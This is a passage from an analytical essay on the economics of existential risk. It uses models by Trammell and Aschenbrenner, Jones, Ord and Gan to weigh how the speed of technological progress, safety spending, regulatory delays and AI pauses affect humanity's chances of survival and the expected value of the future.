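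Twice as many laboratories need twice as much protective equipment, so running the experiments at the same time saves nothing on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings, and they think policy would probably not favour acceleration in this way in other plausible models. The shift from 1 to 5 illustrates how far a response could move the threshold, but it is not an estimate of where the threshold lies.

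### Fixed risk per step and the question of when to stop

In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where the pace of progress doesn't affect cumulative risk, people only have to decide when to stop. Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2023 working paper, later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). People use a powerful AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. If a year of life is worth V times a year's consumption, another year of AI use is worthwhile as long as

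δ × V < g.

People should therefore stop when V reaches g/δ. Since V rises as people grow richer, they become less willing to gamble.

Jones supposes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carry an existential risk of 1 percent a year, though he calls such risk figures "completely made up". Under these assumptions, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, compared with six times today.

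| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the risk were 2 percent a year, g/δ would be 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, for every value of γ in the table.

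If a faster AI doubled both growth and risk, to 20 percent and 2 percent a year, the ratio between them would still be 10. With γ at 2, people would stop at the same level of consumption and accept the same 4 percent total risk, but they would get there in about 2.3 years instead of 4.5.

In both Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, rich people care more about staying alive than about consuming more. Jones's planner can't spend on safety, so it can only reduce risk by giving up further technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can pay to make technology safer. This is why a γ of 2 leads Jones to such caution, while a γ above 1 makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner hopeful.

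In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones says that if AI also halved mortality, the existential risk people should accept would rise from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. This is because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

The case for stopping at a particular level also depends on the exponent ζ being exactly 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, with no state risk and no safety policy, it is never best to stop for good if ζ has any other value. This is because a fast enough jump to better technology carries almost no risk when ζ is below 1, and a slow enough advance carries almost none when ζ is above 1. Jones's stopping rule is therefore useful for a technology whose steps carry a fixed risk, but a small error in the exponent can invalidate it.

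### Governments that do less than the planner would

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophe, even if they discount the future at conventional rates. Shulman and Thornley estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less.

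A rough calculation suggests that even one country could justify the expense. If we value each life at about $10 million, the American figure that Jones uses, and assume the catastrophe would kill everyone, the benefit to the roughly 340 million people in the United States would be about $3.4 trillion. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the total effort, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo through regulation and spending with other main purposes.

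They calculate from Shulman and Thornley's estimate that β would have to be at least 87, not the 2 in their simulation. At 87, giving up 1 percent of consumption today would be worth about twenty times its cost. The simulation's planner, who sensibly spends nothing on safety before year 100 when β is 2, would already be spending heavily. If the estimate is even roughly right, the lack of such spending today is a policy failure, not an early stage of the Kuznets curve.

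Shulman made a broader objection to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft in a comment that another participant quoted in the online discussion. He thought treating policy as a single decision by the whole world assumed away "approximately all of the problem". A world that decided collectively would have no nuclear arsenals, and it would have prepared well enough after earlier coronaviruses such as SARS to stop COVID-19.

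Part of his objection is about free-riding. Even the largest countries contain only a fraction of the people who benefit from safety, and politicians care more about their own terms in office. To get a sense of how much this matters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, suppose the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each producing a twentieth of the danger and caring only about its own people. A country that gave up 1 percent of its consumption would gain only a twentieth as much safety as it would if all twenty did the same.

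At the simulation's values, these countries would start paying for safety about 110 years later than the planner. By then the hazard would be about 1.6 percent a year, and the chance of surviving forever from today would be roughly 2 or 3 percent instead of 65 percent. Thorstad thinks political unity could multiply governments' concern by at most twenty, and he doubts that this would make humanity safe. In this model, however, a factor of twenty accounts for most of the gap between those two chances of survival.

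Free-riding does not make acceleration harmful in this model. A ten-year leap today still lowers cumulative risk by 0.011, because neither the planner nor the twenty countries would have spent anything in the skipped years. But under free-riding, the leap raises the chance of survival by only about 0.03 percentage points, while cooperation would raise it by more than 60 points.

Shulman also objects that countries afraid of conquest may spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, because a country that holds back alone could lose. If this rivalry keeps x at 1 forever, the hazard in the simulation never stops rising.

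### Hazards that rise with consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a similar danger in an economy that AI has fully automated. In one of their scenarios, the hazard rises with consumption, so faster growth raises it. They add that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline in risk that the Kuznets curve predicts.

They think full automation could raise growth to the pace at which computing power has expanded, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and always proportional to consumption. Humanity then has an even chance of lasting about 135 years at 2 percent growth, but only about 25 years at 20 percent growth.

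As with the 100-unit crossing, fast growth looks better if we count risk by the level of consumption reached instead of by year. Reaching ten times today's consumption adds 0.45 to cumulative risk at 2 percent growth but only 0.045 at 20 percent. If people could stop growth at that point and make the world safe, growing fast would be better. If growth continued, catastrophe would be certain at either speed and would come sooner with faster growth.

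If the hazard depends only on consumption, α equals β in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, and technology never makes it easier to be safe at a given standard of living. They show that even a planner who chooses the best policy then has no chance of keeping humanity alive forever. The hope of long-run survival therefore depends on the assumption that better technology lets people consume the same amount more safely.

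### Replies and remaining doubts

The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) partly answers Shulman's point about rivalry. In one of its two models, racing makes the competitors richer, and they eventually stop once they are rich enough. Rivalry therefore need not last forever, though the outcome is often still worse than the one a planner would choose. Countries that fear conquest also may not behave like competitors that mainly want consumption.

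Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede in their abstract that bad enough policy failures can cancel the benefits of acceleration. They also give an example, in which safety improves on a fixed timetable however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If A is √(1+t), cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows faster, as (1+t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

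In the twenty-country example, safety efforts were much too small but still grew with wealth, so acceleration helped a little. To argue that government incompetence makes slower progress safer, one therefore has to show that safety efforts do not keep up when technology accelerates, not just that governments underinvest in safety.

The results also depend on the formulas the economists chose. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's earlier draft the best argument for a time of perils, but objected that it linked risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

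They also tried a formula in which safety consists of layers of protection that fail independently. With the simulation's growth rate and curvature, the hazard then eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent, and people's sacrifices grow more slowly. In another formula, the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, so the planner starts making them while the hazard is still rising. This fits recent history better than a planner who does nothing for a century, but the long-run decline is the same.

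None of these formulas includes AI as a separate danger. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, riceissa asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when many people expect AI to determine humanity's fate within 20 to 100. Alex HT replied that faster growth could shorten the whole curve to decades, but agreed that if AI came in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth might never arrive. The Kuznets curve would help only if societies became willing to pay for safety before their technology reached the level at which AI could destroy them.

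## Checking whether protection keeps pace with technology

Even when a society is willing to pay for safety, protection takes time because legislators have to write laws, agencies have to hire people to enforce them, and researchers have to learn how to make new technology safe. If this work doesn't speed up when technology does, faster technology reaches each dangerous level with less protection in place. This is probably the most common reason for thinking that speed is dangerous, and it makes total risk depend on speed even when the hazard rate contains no speed term.

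In 2022, for example, the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. During a four-year delay, technology advances four units if it moves at one unit a year, and eight units if it moves at two.

### Learning by the calendar

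Suppose that each step in the 100-unit crossing carries a fixed risk of 0.2 percent at first, and that people learn how to reduce this by 2 percent a year. After t years, a step carries a risk of 0.002 × e^(−0.02t). At v units a year, people take v steps a year and finish in 100/v years. Adding up the risk over the crossing gives

X = 0.1 × v × (1 − e^(−2/v)).

At one unit a year, X is 0.086 and the chance of survival is 92 percent. Doubling the speed to two units a year raises X to 0.126 and lowers the chance of survival to 88 percent. Without learning, the chance would be 82 percent at either speed, because the speed exponent is 1. Speed matters with learning because faster progress leaves less time to learn before the later steps. The risk from the last step is 0.03 percent after a century of learning and 0.07 percent after half a century.

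The same learning has a different effect on state risk. If the risk is 0.2 percent per year instead of per step, and again falls by 2 percent a year, then

X = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−2/v)).

The chance of survival is now 92 percent at one unit a year and 94 percent at two. Speed still helps, because the faster world spends only 50 years in danger. It helps less than it would without learning, because the years avoided are the later, safer ones.

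| Speed | Risk per step, no learning | Risk per step, learning | Risk per year, no learning | Risk per year, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit a year | 82 percent | 95 percent | 67 percent | 91 percent |
| One unit a year | 82 percent | 92 percent | 82 percent | 92 percent |
| Two units a year | 82 percent | 88 percent | 90 percent | 94 percent |

For either kind of risk, learning changes the effect of doubling the speed as much as adding about 0.55 to the speed exponent would. The effect of learning appears only when the same technology arrives at different dates. A researcher comparing a busy laboratory with a quiet one in the same year would not find it, since both would have the same safety knowledge.

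When there is both state risk and a risk from each step, whether a small acceleration is safer depends on how fast people learn. If they learn nothing and each step carries a fixed risk, any state risk is enough to make it safer. If they learn at 0.5 percent a year, state risk has to make up more than about 23 percent of today's hazard rate. That threshold rises to 69 percent if they learn at 2 percent a year, and to 97 percent at 5 percent a year.

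Learning also makes stopping technological progress less dangerous. If a yearly risk of 0.2 percent keeps falling by 2 percent a year, a world that stays at today's technology has a 90 percent chance of surviving forever. With a constant state risk, it would have no chance. However, people might run out of ways to make the same technology safer.

All of these results assume that learning depends on calendar time. If people instead reduced the risk by 2 percent with each step they took, the chance of surviving the step risks would be 92 percent at any speed. Technology itself provides some protection. In the abstract of their December 2025 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list faster "technological solutions" as one way growth can reduce risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI could advance so quickly that people have "very little calendar time to react",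 and recommends using AI to speed up safety work too. For step risk, using AI this way would cancel the danger of speed only if it sped up safety work at least as much as AI development.

### Fixed delays and growing queues

Faster technological progress does not always add risk when institutions are slow to respond. Suppose that a world develops 100 units of technology, and each adds 0.01 percent a year to the hazard until a regulator brings it under control, which always takes one year. Each unit then adds 0.01 percent to cumulative risk. A world that advances twice as fast has twice as many uncontrolled technologies at a time, but develops all 100 units in half as many years. The chance of survival is 99 percent either way, so a fixed delay has the same effect as a fixed risk per unit.

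The result changes if the regulator can deal with only one unit at a time. When technology advances one unit a year, the regulator keeps up, and survival is still 99 percent. At two units a year, a queue forms. The last technology arrives in year 50, but the regulator doesn't finish with it until just after year 100, and the chance of surviving until then is 77 percent. Going 10 percent faster than the regulator can work lowers survival from 99 to 95 percent. Going slower than one unit a year doesn't improve survival, because the regulator is already keeping up.

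The Institute for Security and Technology describes this kind of limit in a proposed framework for governing advanced AI. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI, a US government testing centre, before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test every new model in time. If CAISI could hold models back until it finished testing, its capacity would limit the speed of releases, and no untested models would reach the public.

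### When protection falls behind for good

In the example that Trammell and Aschenbrenner give of safety on a fixed timetable, the hazard rate at time t is A/(1+t)². If technology grows as (1+t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth, this becomes

δ = (1+t)^(k−2).

If k is below 1, cumulative risk over all future time is 1/(1−k), which is finite, so survival is possible. If k is 1 or more, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, as it is for risks that fall as 1/n or more slowly.

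The original example starts with a hazard rate of 1 per year, which is implausibly high. If we measure t in centuries and multiply the hazard by 0.1, the initial rate falls to about 0.1 percent a year. The threshold stays the same.

| Growth of technology (k) | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 91 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | 87 percent | 82 percent |
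| 0.9 | 81 percent | 37 percent |
| 1 | 79 percent | Zero |
| 1.5 | 63 percent | Zero |

The thousand-year figures don't change sharply at the threshold. When k is 1.5, protection improves too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, even though the yearly hazard falls forever. Every generation is safer than the last, so each could reasonably think that protection was keeping pace.

If technology grows by a steady percentage, protection has to improve by a steady percentage too. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year and rises in proportion to technology, while protection lowers it by 2 percent a year. The chance of surviving forever is 82 percent if technology grows by 1 percent a year, 67 percent if it grows by 1.5 percent, and zero if it grows by 2 percent.

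Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their example to show a limit of their result. Acceleration along a fixed path lowers state risk only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Their planner, who buys more safety as wealth grows, is at the other extreme. To place a real society between the two, we would need to know how much its protection sped up when its technology did.

### Putting a number on safety research

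Most attempts to estimate the value of extra time for safety work concern AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. If so, delaying such an AI by a year is worthwhile if all other dangers add less than 1 percentage point of risk in that year.

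On Ord's estimates, natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage together add less than 0.01 percentage points of existential risk a year. Adding his 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century, spread evenly, raises the total to about 0.04. Delay would increase the risk only if the guess about safety research were more than about 25 times too high. The strongest argument for hurrying is that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangerous inventions, which may become more of a threat.

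Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also includes safety research in his model of state and step risk from AI, which he uses in several papers from November 2026. The paper on risk ceilings examines what a regulator could safely promise. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether computing power for safety work should be taken from customers or from research into stronger AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long rival countries could keep to a pause. The three papers share a basic model and scenario, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

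In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, K. In the notation of the earlier examples, the hazard rate is

δ = [a(A) + b(A) × Ȧ] × e^(−K).

Here a(A) is the state risk per month and b(A) is the step risk per unit of improvement. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion and keeps protecting people from later, stronger models. Slowing down therefore means that developers know more when they reach each level but also spend more months there.

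Gan took his 18-month scenario, with its 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. The scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. If outside assessors limit each company's risk, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40 percent. The project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

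Gan then works backwards to find how productive safety research must be for the chance of catastrophe to fall from 75 to 40 percent. He treats the assessors' regime as an initial 12-month pause in which the total supply of computing power does not grow and safety research keeps its usual share. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386. To reach 40 percent, each month of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Over the pause, this cuts the later risk to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance.

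The 8.3 percent is therefore another way of stating the project's judgement. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The 2022 guess of 1 percentage point a year would remove about 3 percent of cumulative risk in the first year, while Gan's figure removes 64 percent in a year. The figures describe different periods, and AI might well make researchers faster in the later one, but a twentyfold difference leaves a modeller with very little to rely on.

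### Slowing AI with and without useful research

The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under three rules for slowing AI, each of which delays development by up to 12 months. The first cuts research into stronger AI from 50 to about 8 percent of a company's computing power and raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent. The second imposes a pause and shifts the freed computing power to safety. The third requires companies to use older models when they develop new ones. At full speed, the chance is 75 percent in every column.

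| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power for stronger AI, more for safety | 16 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 20 percent | 54 percent | 70 percent |
| Older models for AI research | 68 percent | 87 percent | 92 percent |

If safety research is useless, the first and third rules make catastrophe more likely, because developers spend longer operating dangerous models and learn nothing from the extra time. Using older models does the most harm, because most of the time it adds comes near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The first rule still helps a great deal even if research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumed.

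A pause lowers the risk even when safety research is useless, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers later pass through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that the hazard rate at each level doesn't depend on speed. If moving faster raises the hazard rate, the rush after a pause could increase the overall risk.

A limit on monthly risk can also increase the total risk. In one of Gan's simulations, a company has to slow down whenever its hazard reaches a ceiling. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling lengthens development by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 95 percent. This happens because the company is exposed to risk for many more months, even though each is safer than the worst months at full speed.

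The best time for a pause depends on three quantities. A short pause lowers total risk if

m × R > w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, R is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly risk of operating the current model. At the start of the scenario, the left side is 0.119 and the right side only 0.002. Waiting becomes harmful just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

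The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan finds that waiting is better only under certain conditions. If safety research stays equally productive and its results remain useful, pausing at once is best. If its productivity triples by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9. Even then, waiting until month 9 only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, from 30 percent with an immediate pause.

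Nick Bostrom takes up the same question in a 2026 working paper on the best timing for superintelligence. By Gan's account, Bostrom also weighs the safety gained by waiting against the danger of waiting, and in his multi-phase model a later pause can be worth more. Bostrom lists a build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire, whereas in Gan's scenario the build-up makes an early pause safer. The disagreement is again about whether faster steps are riskier.

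Rivals may also limit how much calendar time anyone can gain. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing during a joint pause, so by the end of the second year a country that secretly resumed work could catch up in less than six months. Gan calculates that a voluntary agreement could last about 19 months before the cost of monitoring outweighed the benefits, or about 25 months if both sides also carried out verified safety research. He assumes the countries' payoffs and monitoring costs, so these figures are also illustrations.

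### Speeding up protection alone

Slowing technology can help protection keep up, and so can developing protection faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well do more to prevent a catastrophic pandemic than speeding or slowing all research. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development.

We can compare the options in the 100-unit crossing. Protection starts out improving at 2 percent a year, and doubling that rate makes it 4 percent.

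| Change | Survival if risk comes from steps | Survival if risk comes from years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 percent | 92 percent |
| Technology advances twice as fast | 88 percent | 94 percent |
| Protection improves twice as fast | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Both | 92 percent | 96 percent |

If we don't know which kind of risk dominates, we can't tell whether faster technology is safer, but faster protection helps in both cases. Under step risk, doubling the speed of protection reduces risk exactly as much as halving the speed of technology would, and it doesn't delay the other benefits of progress.

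*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes such a policy as redirecting effort from accelerating science to other goals, so it need not aim to slow science down. The paper points to growth models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. Winter and Bullock (2026) apply a similar idea to government in *Radical Optionality*. They recommend building the state's capacity to regulate AI competently, while avoiding heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. In the queue example, this would mean hiring more regulatory staff before the queue formed.

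Gan estimates that in the AI scenario, redirecting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance in AI. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of services over the 18-month period. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the same policy would cut it to 14 percent. Both reductions again depend on the assumed productivity of safety research.

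The main objection is that people cannot separate protective technologies from dangerous ones. A method for making an AI follow instructions reliably may also make it more capable and profitable. The AI Futures Project expects most AI research to mix the two. It thinks regulators would find them very hard to tell apart, partly because companies know more about their own work than regulators do.

This objection weakens the case for selective acceleration, but under step risk it would defeat that case only if the link between protection and technology were very strong. If doubling the speed of protection also made technology advance 25 percent faster, the chance of surviving the crossing would still rise from 92 to 94 percent. The benefit would disappear only if technology also advanced twice as fast. In one of Gan's simulations, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers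 the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 46 percent. If a fifth of the safety computing power also went towards making AI more capable, the chance would fall to 47 percent instead. A company that relabelled its ordinary research as safety work would gain none of this protection.

To discourage companies from relabelling product research as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results of their required safety research. A company that used the computing power reserved for safety to improve its products would then pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their most advanced systems out of the experiments, which would make the research less useful. The project therefore suggests reserving about 5 percent of computing power at first and raising the share towards 25 percent only if the published work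 improves safety more than capability.

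## What each assumption implies for the value of progress

Faster progress can make humanity more likely to survive and still make the expected future worse. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent this year and 0.2 percent in every later year, because the next inventions are more dangerous. If technology jumped ahead by a year today, people would avoid this year's 0.1 percent risk, so they would be slightly more likely to reach any later level of technology. But their expected future would fall from 500.5 years to 500, because they would have skipped the safest year.

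Under a constant hazard rate, faster progress can improve the future without changing the chance of survival. To estimate the value of progress, a modeller therefore needs both the chance of survival and the flow value, which is the value of one year of civilisation at its current quality.

### Ord's fixed and moving end dates

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Ord imagined moving everything a year ahead, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms. Life has tended to get better, so reaching each stage a year sooner should make almost every future year better than it would have been. Ord argued that this reasoning overlooks what happens at the end of humanity's future.

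Suppose first that humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out. Advancing progress by a year then replaces one year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality. If life by then is ten times as good as now, the net gain is worth nine years at today's quality.

The advance might also bring extinction forward by a year, as it would if some future invention were bound to kill everyone soon after its discovery. People would then reach every later stage of progress a year sooner but spend no longer in any of them, so they would lose one year at today's quality of life.

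Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a book chapter, gives both results as formulas. For a short advance of t years, the change in the total value of the future is

(final flow value − present flow value) × t, if the end date is fixed;

−(present flow value) × t, if the end date moves too.

Neither formula contains the length of humanity's future, so advancing progress by a year is worth no more in a world that lasts a billion years than in one that lasts a million, unless the longer-lasting world is better at its end.

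A permanent speed-up is different because its effects grow with time. If progress becomes permanently 1 percent faster and the end comes proportionally sooner, a 10,000-year future becomes 99 years shorter. If the end date is fixed, people instead spend 99 more years at roughly the final quality of life and 99 fewer at the average quality, so they gain only if the final years are better than average.

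Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he takes no view on which kind of end is more likely. He adds that even a small chance of a fixed end could be enough to justify progress. If the final years are ten times as good as today's, a 10 percent chance of gaining one of them exactly offsets the loss of a year now.

### What a skipped year is worth

Nobody knows when humanity will end, so a modeller needs a version of Ord's argument that uses probabilities. One commenter on his essay supplied most of it by treating progress as a Markov process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on how advanced the world is now. The expected value of the future from today's level is then the value people can expect before they reach the next level, plus their chance of reaching that level multiplied by the expected value of the future from there.

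Take a step that would normally last a year. Let u be this year's flow value, d the risk of catastrophe this year, and V the expected value of the whole future, including this year. For simplicity, suppose that a catastrophe can come only at the end of a year, so people enjoy u in any case. If W is the expected value of the future from next year's level, then

V = u + (1−d) × W, and so W = (V−u)/(1−d).

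Under state risk, a leap to next year's level avoids this year's risk. The world exchanges V for W, and the change is

W − V = (dV − u)/(1−d).

dV is the benefit of avoiding the year's danger, and u is the value lost by not living through the year. The leap is worthwhile if dV is greater than u.

Under transition risk with a speed exponent of 1, the leap carries the skipped year's risk with it. The world reaches W only with probability 1−d, so the change is

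(1−d) × W − V = −u.

The next table gives the results when d is 0.1 percent and u is 1, so all values are in years at today's quality.

| Expected value of the future (V) | Leap avoids the year's risk | Leap carries the year's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Loses half a year | Loses 1 year |
| 1,000 years | Breaks even | Loses 1 year |
| 10,000 years | Gains about 9 years | Loses 1 year |

Modest assumptions are enough to make the future worth 10,000 years. If quality is constant, the hazard rate only has to stay at 0.1 percent a year for a century and then fall to about 1 in 11,000 a year.

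If the chance of reaching the next level is close to 1, it makes little difference for short futures, but it matters for long ones. The commenter, who at first left this chance out and then put it back, concluded that it made little difference without limiting the claim to short futures. In the bottom row of the table, the chance is 99.9 percent, and the missing 0.1 percent is worth ten years.

If a leap avoids only part of the year's risk, the formula still holds with d replaced by that part. For example, if half of the 0.1 percent is state risk, which the leap avoids, and the leap still carries the other half, a world with a future worth 10,000 years gains about four years. If the leap instead doubles the skipped year's risk, as it might when the exponent is above 1, the same world loses about 11 years.

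Under a constant hazard with constant quality, V equals u/d, which is Thorstad's formula with the present year counted in full. Then dV equals u, and the leap changes nothing, because the world has the same prospects after it as before. If quality rises each year by 1 percent of today's level, the leap makes every later year better by 0.01. The world can expect 1,000 such years, so it gains the value of ten years at today's quality. A constant hazard and steadily improving lives therefore together imply that faster progress is good.

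The sign of u also matters. Someone who counts the suffering of factory-farmed animals may think the present year does more harm than good. In that case u is negative, and skipping the year is a gain even when the leap carries its full risk. Ord allows for this exception.

### Why Ord and the economists seem to disagree

In the online thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a reader offered Aschenbrenner's case for growth as an answer to Ord. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can improve humanity's chance of survival, while Ord finds that it can lose humanity a year with no benefit in return. These results can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about what else changes when progress speeds up.

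When Ord moves the end date, he moves the whole survival curve, so people have the same chance of reaching any given level of technology but get there a year sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main case moves the hazard curve instead, which removes the skipped year's danger. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Ord distinguishes these two cases and matches the first to Bostrom's transition risk and the second to his state risk. In a third case, Ord keeps the end date fixed, and the survival curve keeps its calendar dates, as it does under a constant hazard. He accepts in the chapter that an advance could be valuable again if it skipped a year's risk, and says that Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft reached similar conclusions.

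The gap between the answers depends on how much the future is worth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. Suppose that "forever" means the billion years that Ord says the Earth will remain habitable, and that quality of life never changes. The future is then worth about 650 million years, and escaping one year of state risk is worth 0.1 percent of that, or 650,000 years. The lost year hardly matters in comparison, so under state risk anything that improves survival in this world also improves its expected future.

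If the risk comes from the advances themselves, the same leap does not avoid it, and the benefit of 650,000 years disappears. The world loses a year now and has a 65 percent chance of gaining an extra year just before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so it loses about a third of a year overall. If life were ten times as good by then, the world would instead gain the equivalent of 5.5 years at today's quality of life. For someone who cares about the very long run, deciding between state and transition risk therefore matters far more than estimating how much better life will get.

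### Do worlds with a fixed end matter more?

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an online essay, accepts Ord's distinction but still argues for acceleration. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, with people living close together, concentrated power and unwise leaders, and it probably ended early. Civilisations that last until an outside event ends them should therefore hold most of the value, so people should plan for that case, in which faster progress is good.

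The argument is right that the probabilities are not all that matters, but it compares the total value of each world, when a planner needs to know how much a year's advance would change that value. If one world has ten times as much value as another only because it lasts ten times as long at today's quality, a year's advance adds nothing to it. In the other world, the advance brings the end forward, so that world still loses a year.

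Whether an advance is worthwhile depends on the quality of the final years. If fixed and self-inflicted ends are equally likely, an advance is worthwhile as long as the final years before a fixed end are more than twice as good as today's. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* raises the possibility that self-inflicted ends are much more common, for example 15 times as likely as fixed ones. The final years would then have to be more than 16 times as good as today's.

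Space settlement could easily meet that condition on some views. Ord notes that the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets. If value grows in proportion to the number of settled worlds, and a billion of them are still flourishing when a fixed end comes, even a one in a billion chance of that outcome would make up for the lost year. But philosophers disagree about whether a larger civilisation is better in proportion to its size. A civilisation that lasts until the stars fade could also spend ages in decline, and an advance would then give it one more year of decline in exchange for a year today. Ord finds that the best advance in that case lasts until civilisation reaches its peak and then wears off.

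The essay acknowledges that acceleration might also make a self-inflicted end more likely. If it does, a planner can't treat the chances of the two kinds of end as fixed. When the future is worth 10,000 years, each extra 0.01 percentage points of risk reduces its expected value by one year.

### Does the world need progress to stay safe?

Another group of replies holds that progress protects humanity, for example by bringing forward the day when people can stop natural disasters. Ord doubts that this helps much because natural risk is so low, but even a tiny risk matters if the future is long enough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the upper limit on natural risk at 1 in 870,000 a year. If a leap brings all the man-made risk with it but avoids one year of natural risk at that rate, it is worthwhile when the future is worth more than 870,000 years. For a future worth 650 million years, the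 leap would gain the equivalent of about 750 years.

If the man-made risk is 0.1 percent a year, this gain disappears once faster progress raises that risk by just one part in 870, because the increase cancels the natural risk avoided. The true natural risk could also be far below the upper limit, which would make the gain even smaller. So the reply works only for someone confident that speed has almost no effect on the danger of new technology.

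A second version is that societies decline without continued progress. One commenter on Ord's essay described the view that institutions then decay and populations shrink, perhaps within decades, leaving civilisation more exposed to supervolcanoes and wars. If so, stagnation may be dangerous even when the technology itself is safe.

Ord's argument is compatible with this, since he compares today's pace with a slightly faster one, not with a halt. The danger of stopping is not in itself a reason to speed up, just as a cyclist who would fall if she stopped does not therefore have a reason to pedal harder. Ord mentions the common claim that the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5 percent a year. Someone who believes this has a reason to speed up growth from 2 percent, but perhaps also a reason not to speed it up from 5 percent.

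Defending acceleration on these grounds requires an estimate of how much a little extra growth at today's pace reduces the danger of decline. If the future is worth 10,000 years and the leap carries its own risk, the leap has to make a fatal decline at least 0.01 percentage points less likely to make up for the lost year. Historical evidence that prosperous societies do better than stagnant ones does not establish even this small effect, because the effect is on the chance that civilisation ends, not on the quality of life before then.

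### Can anyone advance everything at once?

Several readers objected that no policy could move all of civilisation forward by a year. A government can fund a laboratory or reform a court, but it can't advance science, wealth, wisdom and culture at the same pace. Another reader thought nearly the opposite, that economic growth, peace and democratic values reinforce each other so strongly that nobody can advance one without the others.

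Even if the first objection is right, a uniform advance is still a useful benchmark. Suppose that advancing everything by a year would lose one year of value, and that advancing only defensive technology and good government would gain two. If the effects simply add up, advancing everything else must lose three. Ord makes the general point in his Forethought essay that when progress as a whole is harmful and some parts of it are good, the remaining parts are worse than the whole. The objection therefore supports selective acceleration, but not speeding up research of every kind.

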